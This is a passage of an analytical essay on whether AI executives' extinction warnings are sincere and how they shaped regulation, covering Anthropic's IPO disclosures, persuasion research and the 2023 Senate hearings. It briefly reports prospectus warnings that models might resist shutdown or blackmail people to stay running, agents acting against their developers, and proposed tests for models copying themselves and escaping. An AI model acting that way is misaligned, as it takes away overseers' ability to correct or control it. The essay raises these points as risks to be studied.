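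Investors also had reason to doubt that the companies would act on the call. Luria pointed out that the companies had not announced a moratorium on training, and said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety, but how much the company gave up by waiting depends on whether it would otherwise have been ready.

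Anthropic was already preparing to go public, having announced in June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Outlook India, writing the day before the sell-off, found no evidence that Amodei had timed his essay to suit the offering or that it had hurt investor confidence. The timing is compatible with either view of his motives, since a company about to sell shares has more to lose if a warning frightens investors and more to gain if it impresses them.

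### What Anthropic told investors

For years Anthropic could talk about extinction without legal consequences. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued in September 2026 that such talk had been "unusually cheap" for the company and had helped set it apart from competitors. But Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign any statements about the danger in a prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word those statements.

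The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing that autumn devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's had 38 out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It added that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could hurt Anthropic's business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports further warnings that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

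These statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. US securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company whose leaders privately thought extinction was very unlikely might therefore still have mentioned it, particularly after its employees had discussed it in public.

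Anthropic's wording about the danger in its prospectus is more revealing than its decision to mention it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down considerably to sound like a normal company. If its leaders believed that fear of extinction attracted investors, it would be odd for them to play it down in a document written for investors. Yet in their letter in the same document, the founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a consequence of the power, much as Serazio describes.

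Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's IPO, above the $70 to $78 range the company had first proposed, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17.1 percent above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

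The warnings evidently didn't ruin the sale, but they may not have helped it either. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, and some buyers may have wanted a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Prospective buyers' estimates of its value had also fallen, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links that decline to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in the wider market. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had spent the previous three years reassuring people instead.

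### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's best evidence that the leaders are sincere is how early they started talking about the danger. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and he was not working in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to prevent such a race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise more money and win.

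Altman also warned about AI before he had anything to sell. He wrote his blog post in February 2015, and that June, while helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete that the founders' concern about extinction was usually genuine.

The early dates are good evidence that the leaders didn't invent the danger to sell a product. But they also weaken the claim that the warnings reflect inside knowledge, because Amodei can't have known in 2013 what he later saw in Anthropic's models. People who already believed that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful were the most likely to start companies to build it, and that belief supports both the fear and the ambition. In Eagly and colleagues' terms, the early dates largely rule out reporting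 bias but not knowledge bias.

To show that the danger is real as well as sincerely feared, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher. The survey is better evidence than a chief executive's essay because most of these researchers had no product to promote. Someone who trusts it has less need for executives' warnings, but executives can add news of what their latest systems do. Amodei did this in his September essay when he cited recent incidents in which AI agents had acted against their developers' intentions, including at Anthropic.

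### GPT-2 and the charge of false alarm

A speaker can be sincere and well informed and still raise the alarm too easily. Critics point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei was its research director. The company at first released only a smaller version because of the harm the full model might do. It published the full model later that year, and nothing terrible happened. Czerniawski argues that because such predictions failed, people should demand evidence for the next ones. According to the Straits Times column, withholding the model only made people more curious about what OpenAI was building.

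The usual reply is that OpenAI never said GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe. As Czerniawski himself notes, the company was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. A company can also hold back a model as a precaution without predicting that it will cause harm. If it holds back every model with a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, about 19 out of 20 decisions will look unnecessary afterwards, but the policy may still be sensible. Some of the misuse that worried OpenAI did occur with stronger models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for fraud, surveillance and cyber operations.

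The reply is a better defense of OpenAI's decision than of its warnings as evidence. Alexander, who thinks Amodei is sincere, describes him at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone like that would often warn when there was no danger. In the worked example, raising the chance of a warning in a safe world from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the hearer's final belief in the danger from 50 to 25 percent. The drop is the same whether the extra warnings come from greed or nervousness.

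People could judge this better if the leaders made more claims that can be checked against events. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is almost impossible to check, since we would probably survive even if the estimate were correct. In his September essay, by contrast, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By September 2027, people should have a better idea of whether he was right, although "could be capable" leaves plenty of room for argument.

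## How a warning can reassure

A legislator can believe a warning completely and still come away less inclined to regulate. On the reassurance reading, the legislator reasons roughly like this:

- The speaker sees the danger.
- The speaker knows the technology better than almost anyone.
- The speaker goes on building it.
- The danger must therefore be manageable in the speaker's hands.
- Outside restriction is therefore less urgent.

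People seldom spell this reasoning out. Similarly, without constructing an argument, a nervous airline passenger relaxes when he sees the crew joking before take-off because people who know the risks are getting on the same plane.

Each step can fail. An executive who sees one danger clearly, such as loss of control, may overlook others, such as fraud. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how to control one far cleverer than its makers, which nobody has ever done. Neither skill makes someone a good judge of laws.

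The weakest step in this argument is the inference that leaders who keep building must be confident. A pilot who distrusts a plane can keep it on the ground by refusing to fly, but the head of an AI company expects competitors to continue if he stops. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent if his company stays in the race and 30 percent if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. He will keep building. He might put the chance at 5 percent if a binding rule held every company back, but he can't bring that about by stopping alone. In that case, his continued work isn't evidence of confidence, and his beliefs support outside restriction.

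Amodei has explained Anthropic's founding in similar terms, and his September 2026 call for companies to slow down also suggests that competition had determined how fast they moved. Ambition can have a similar effect. Someone who stands to gain a fortune and a place in history may accept a risk that other people, who share only the danger, would refuse.

The conclusion about regulation doesn't follow easily either. A careful company may be able to manage its own models, but it can't manage its competitors' models. Even a danger that companies know how to manage may call for a law, because they may not always take the precautions they know how to take. Governments require airlines to maintain their aircraft, for example, even though airlines already know how.

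A bad argument can still persuade people, however, and psychologists have studied some of the reasons.

### Stealing thunder

Stealing thunder is a courtroom tactic in which a defence lawyer brings up the worst evidence against her client before the prosecutor can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic with two mock trials.

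In the first trial, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third, the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second trial, 148 students heard a negligence case in which the damaging fact concerned the plaintiff's key witness. The opposing lawyer revealed it, the witness revealed it himself, or nobody mentioned it. In both trials, the fact did significantly less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first. A statistical analysis suggested that the admission made the speaker more credible, which in turn affected the verdict.

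Confessing is usually second best, though. Kotowski (2004) reviewed this research in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* and found that in formal settings such as courts and election campaigns, speakers were most persuasive when the bad news never came out. Confessing therefore makes sense for someone who expects others to reveal the news anyway. AI executives were in that position by May 2023, two months after Bengio and more than a thousand others signed the letter calling for a pause.

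A lawyer who admits something damaging to the case doesn't need to play it down. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence on their own as less damaging. Something similar may happen when a chief executive calmly says that his product could end humanity. Listeners who can't reconcile his words with his manner may decide that he means something milder.

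Explaining the confession also increases trust. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments about Brian, a politician or doctor who had done something wrong. In one, he had campaigned against corruption, and his team then took money from a banned donor. Participants found Brian more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert, when his confession explained why he was coming forward or how he had discovered the problem, even when he did nothing to put things right. An executive who publishes a long essay on why he feels bound to speak out may benefit in the same way.

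The speaker's reputation also matters. In an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) found that organisations that disclosed their own crises kept more trust if they already had a good reputation. If that carries over to AI, developers that market themselves as safety-focused should gain more from warnings than companies with a record of carelessness.

The tactic stops working when people notice it. In the study by Dolnik and colleagues, the effect vanished once a lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. Lee (2016) found in *Weathering the crisis* that organisations lost the benefit of disclosing a crisis before the press did when participants knew the message was meant to persuade them. Critics have been calling extinction warnings a sales pitch since 2023, so the tactic may no longer work on some legislators. They may instead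 have become suspicious of everything the companies propose, which would be a discrediting effect.

Williams and colleagues did not study AI, and the comparison is loose. Their students assigned blame for a past event, while legislators must judge a future danger. The experiments also show only that bad news does less damage when the person it hurts reveals it than when an opponent does. An executive's warning could therefore still frighten people, though less than the same warning from Hinton.

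### Admitting a conflict of interest

Executives who warn about AI also profit from it. They have a conflict of interest, because the honest advice they owe listeners may not benefit them. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict so that listeners can allow for it, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave listeners worse off.

Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their experiment. The researchers assigned each of 147 students to be an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value of the coins.

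The researchers paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator was, and others according to how far the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, the researchers disclosed the adviser's pay arrangement to the estimator in large, bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

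| Average result | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew by only about $2.50, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly. Their earnings also fell, though the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

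The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Others may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

The students tended to undervalue the coin jars, so inflated advice sometimes pulled their guesses toward the truth, which weakens the result. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the disclosure group's average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

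The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 participants, in which the task was to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,500 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was kept secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

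Loewenstein and colleagues also found that disclosure can increase the pressure to follow bad advice. In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one clearly better than the other, and some advisers won a prize of their own if the chooser picked the worse roll. Among people who received bad advice, 52 percent followed it when the adviser did not disclose this incentive, compared with 81 percent when the adviser did, although the second group said they trusted the advice less. They felt uncomfortable refusing, apparently because a refusal would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Deciding in private or after a delay weakened the effect. A senator who faces a chief executive at a public hearing may feel a little of this pressure, but few senators are afraid of giving offence, and they normally have time to reconsider before a vote.

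Disclosure does help in some experiments, when listeners get feedback on earlier advice or can punish advisers who misled them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas biased advisers in real life often believe what they say. Warnings of extinction are an extreme case, because no one can check them against the outcome afterward, as participants in an experiment can.

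Advice from someone without a conflict of interest can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it did so only under nearly perfect conditions. People had to get both opinions at the same time, know which adviser had the conflict, and be able to see that the conflicted advice was biased. A hearing that puts an executive next to an independent scientist meets some of these conditions, but legislators may still be unable to tell whose advice is biased.

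Cain and colleagues did not study AI either. The closest parallel to what they studied is an executive who admits that his company profits from AI and then recommends a policy. He may feel freer to recommend whatever suits the company, and legislators may not discount his advice enough. But a warning that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself disclose a conflict of interest, since an executive can say that AI might kill everyone without mentioning what his company would gain from the law he proposes.

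### Warners as advisers on the remedy

When people warn of a danger that few others understand, they are the obvious ones to ask what to do about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this point in Undark in 2023, arguing that talk of extinction "elevates the status of the people closest to AI".

Legislators need to consult different people depending on which danger worries them. They can ask rejected applicants, civil rights lawyers and outside statisticians whether hiring software discriminates, but to find out whether an unreleased model might escape its developer's control, they mostly have to ask the developer. Company staff can then influence which dangers officials take seriously and which remedies they consider practical. Some senators deferred to Altman in this way at a hearing in May 2023.

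Calo expected the resulting remedies to be cheap for the companies: vague white papers, workshops, and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. The voluntary pledges companies made later in 2023 fit that prediction fairly well. But a company can also recommend strict measures, and officials can take technical advice from its staff without letting them choose the rules.

Executives may not need to talk of extinction to get this access. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates about their industries, usually while playing down the risks. On this view, AI executives are prominent because their companies have money and power. That is probably most of the explanation, but the warnings could also give AI executives an authority on safety that tobacco executives never had.

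### The distraction thesis

According to the distraction thesis, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI already causes. This differs from the reassurance argument, since a legislature could neglect biased hiring software because it was busy writing strict limits for frontier developers.

Calo argues that money and attention are finite, and that the signatories of the extinction statement seemed to acknowledge this when they used the word "priority". He adds that calling attention to a hypothetical threat demands much less of companies than dealing with errors, bias, surveillance and energy use. An essay in The Atlantic the same year called the warnings a "decoy". A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

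A more recent version comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research rather than dispute the evidence directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives, by contrast, talk about potential disasters, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks.

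Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in how officials talked. Documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says she later pressed for a weaker AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

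This sequence would fit both the reassurance reading and the distraction thesis. But it doesn't show that the warnings changed von der Leyen's mind, and she could have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law. Kayser-Bril also treats the pause letter of March 2023 as part of the industry's strategy, although Altman and Hassabis declined to sign it. He doubts that executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

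*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction thesis as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future systems.

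The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. The philosophers' analysis examines whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase than fear of extinction. They also think some of the money could pay for work on present harms.

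They also find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable."

President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on faked content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

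The philosophers deny that the second premise holds in general, because attention to one risk can lead people to consider others. They grant some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, may help with discrimination but do little to prevent a takeover by AI. Overall they find the thesis largely unsupported, and cite evidence that both public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown.

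That evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if attention to present harms grew, it may have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Biden's order covered both kinds of risk, but we can't tell from a list of topics how much time and money officials spent on each. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. This gives him a stake in the answer, though it is no reason to dismiss the analysis.

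### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the thesis directly in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each study, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact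 would be.

Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it. Their rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they applied a stricter standard because with so many tests a few will seem to succeed by luck.

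The second study found weak evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed that stricter standard. The larger third study found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

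The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction thesis, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because participants rated each danger separately and could be very worried about all of them. A legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so spending time on one subject leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

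Hoes and Gilardi also surveyed the public, who don't draft laws or meet chief executives. A single set of headlines may have less effect than years of news coverage or a private briefing from someone a legislator admires. Above all, they varied what the warning was about but not who gave it, so their results can't show whether a warning from Altman reassures people more than the same warning from an independent scientist.

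Researchers could test that by sending legislators the same warning, attributed to Altman in some copies and to Hinton or a government scientist in others. They could then ask the legislators how serious the danger is, whether the companies can manage it, and how urgently a binding law is needed. Schiff and Schiff have already run an experiment on how state legislators respond to messages about AI.

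## Washington in 2023: hearings, voluntary commitments and an executive order

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each warned the US Senate of serious danger from AI and asked for binding rules. Transcripts record the senators' replies, and over the next few months Congress and the White House had to decide how to respond. This makes 2023 the first real test of whether the warnings spurred regulation or reassured the people who would write it.

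### Altman's testimony in May

On 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), suggests that his earlier warnings were part of the reason he was there. Blumenthal told him he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise", and that this was why the senators wanted to hear from him.

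Altman described AI's dangers more mildly at the hearing than he had on his blog in 2015. Blumenthal read out Altman's blog sentence about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied that the jobs of the future would be better. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, objected that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman responded, without mentioning extinction, that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

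John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was blunter. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He also asked them to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI and might damage it by regulating anyway. Then he wanted two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, and could take the licence away
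- safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape
- audits by independent experts, who would check whether a model met the standards

Altman was asking for outside restrictions strong enough to close a company. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether a company that lost its licence should be put out of business, Altman said that the agency should clearly have that power.

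But Altman wanted licences mainly for systems that did not exist yet. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what current models could do. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he would have preferred to use a model's abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also wanted to spare startups and open-source developers.

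Hawley asked about the six-month pause that Musk and others had called for in March. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach. He also said that OpenAI had seen nothing that would stop it from training its next model.

### How the senators responded

Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic and said he couldn't recall seeing large companies "come before us and plead with us to regulate them". Statements against interest are persuasive because they are surprising, and the companies' pleas seem to have made Durbin pay attention. But he doubted that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise.

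In his opening remarks, Durbin said that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down, but he called its record on new technology humbling and said that Congress would have to "scramble to keep up". Courthouse News took the remarks as advice to go slowly, but Durbin said he wanted to act because he regretted how Congress had handled social media. He was unhappy with the result of Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal, Graham, Chris Coons and Cory Booker also brought up Congress's failure on social media. Hawley explained the timing differently, saying that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

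The clearest sign that Altman's position carried weight came when Graham questioned Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Graham said he didn't understand how she could think that about what might be the most transformative technology ever. He then asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency, and Altman answered that OpenAI had been clear about the downsides. OpenAI's warning had made IBM's objection harder to defend. However, Graham had cited the licensing of nuclear power plants as a model before he asked Altman about licences, so he may have been looking for agreement rather than advice.

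Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch as supporting a federal AI agency at the hearing. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that the country "absolutely" had to have one. He did not get the idea from the testimony, because he had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House the year before. Altman's support may still have made it easier to persuade colleagues.

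Other exchanges look more like deference. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to recommend others. He also told Kennedy he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance, which made his advice look disinterested. Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said he found Altman's values compelling. Marcus, a critic of the industry, volunteered that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for private meetings that were "helping to guide what we're going to do".

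The senators mostly remained interested in binding rules, although on the reassurance reading this trust should have made them less so. Blumenthal sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part, but he argued for a stronger regulator, warning that company scientists would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. Booker followed his praise by pointing out that most industries resist even reasonable regulation, and concluded that the country needed enforceable safety rules. Kennedy had put his question about reforms to all three witnesses, so he was deferring to the panel at least as much as to Altman.

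Booker and Blumenthal rejected a pause, the most severe restriction under discussion. Booker said that no institution existed to enforce one, and Blumenthal said that foreign adversaries would not wait. Neither argued that OpenAI had the danger under control.

Hawley distrusted the idea of a regulatory agency. Agencies, he said, "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he wanted to let people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. He was complaining about agencies in general and did not tie this to Altman's support for one, so it isn't evidence of a discrediting effect. Extinction was not among his main concerns. His list of AI's harms covered jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections, and his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

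### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei focused on a more specific danger when he testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, called the threat to humanity as a whole "at least potentially real", but thought it too abstract and distant for policy to address directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on what AI might do within two to three years, above all in biology.

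Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the necessary steps require expertise that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which makes an attack harder. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated the trend and found a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years. Near the end of the hearing, he told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026 and said there was some chance of trouble in 2024.

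He made three recommendations:

- Secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models, and require companies such as Anthropic to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- Require new models to pass rigorous safety tests during training and before release, with outside auditing.
- Pay for research on how to test AI, since the science was in its infancy. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, should oversee the work.

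Amodei acknowledged that strict testing might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and said that this might be necessary. Few companies tell a legislature that their industry may have to slow down, so this is a better candidate for a statement against interest than Altman's call for an agency, although it would have hurt Amodei's interests only if Congress acted.

Amodei also explained why Anthropic was building something so dangerous. He wrote that AI's benefits could be enormous, and that America's adversaries would not give it up if the United States did. He also argued that powerful AI is often the best defence against powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safeguards and warn others. A senator could easily have taken this as reassurance, but Amodei added in his spoken remarks that "private action is not enough".

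The senators could not check Amodei's main finding because he understandably described it only in outline, though he offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation research institute, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. This gave Amodei some independent support, which makes his warning more credible but his influence harder to isolate, since senators had already heard about the danger from someone who did not run an AI company. Senators of both parties expressed alarm about biological attacks, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

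### Blumenthal's change of mind

Blumenthal had spent part of the May hearing explaining how new agencies fail. He opened the July hearing by saying, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". In the transcript, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he also lists possible rules, beginning with licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. Later he told the witnesses that their warning "ought to give us impetus" to create a body that could set standards and research countermeasures.

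This is the closest either transcript comes to direct evidence that a warning encouraged regulation. Blumenthal reported reaching a new conclusion and said that a warning was a reason to act on it. But the warning did not come from Amodei alone. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, who wanted licences, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wanted regulators to force dangerous systems off the market. Blumenthal also said that the testimony had "reinforced" fears he kept hearing from people in Connecticut, so the witnesses had not created those fears. He was also speaking in public, where politicians often flatter witnesses.

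The scientists and executives also borrowed from each other. Bengio, a scientist with no AI company to promote, used Altman's warning to support his own and made it stronger. He told the senators that, as Altman had said, things "could go terribly wrong", but Altman had actually said "quite wrong".

Blumenthal more directly credited testimony for a bill that he and Hawley had introduced in June to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Witnesses at the subcommittee's earlier hearings had said that the protection should not apply to AI, and he said the senators had acted "based on that feedback". But the bill concerned lawsuits and had little to do with catastrophe. Blumenthal had also said in May that about 15 years earlier he had wanted to abolish Section 230, so the witnesses may have given him an opportunity to do something he already wanted to do.

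Hawley showed no sign of being reassured. He was sure that AI would be good for the companies but much less sure that it would be good for everyone else. He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, which news reports had put at 10 percent or more. When Amodei described his efforts to make Claude ethical, Hawley replied that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder".

### The voluntary commitments of 21 July

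Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies made eight promises, including to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks, guard their models against theft, and develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated material. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and they carried no penalties of their own.

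On the reassurance reading, governments will accept promises of this kind in place of law. Blumenthal commended President Biden for recognising the need to act, but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". For example, he said, Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts to test its model for months, while another company had apparently given the same job to graduate students, and the commitments did not distinguish between the two. He also used the commitments to argue for legislation, saying they showed that the goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Amodei wrote that Congress could go further by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to pass them.

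The White House also treated the promises as provisional. It said in July that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Under the companies' own text, the promises would last until regulations on the same issues took effect. A president can't create a licensing system for AI without Congress, so the administration was not giving up a rule it could have imposed that summer.

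The warnings may have had little to do with the voluntary commitments. Meta and Amazon made the commitments too, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement and Amazon's had given no similar warning. Companies often accept mild commitments when they expect stricter rules, whatever they believe about extinction.

### A licensing framework and nine closed forums

In early September Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report serious incidents. The oversight body could audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue them.

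The framework is the best evidence from 2023 for the view that leaders' warnings spur regulation. It came after the warnings and included the licences, tests and audits that Altman had requested. It also went further than he had, since he had said that licensing was not meant for what existing models could do, and the senators named one of OpenAI's existing models. That would be an odd result if OpenAI had simply been getting what it lobbied for.

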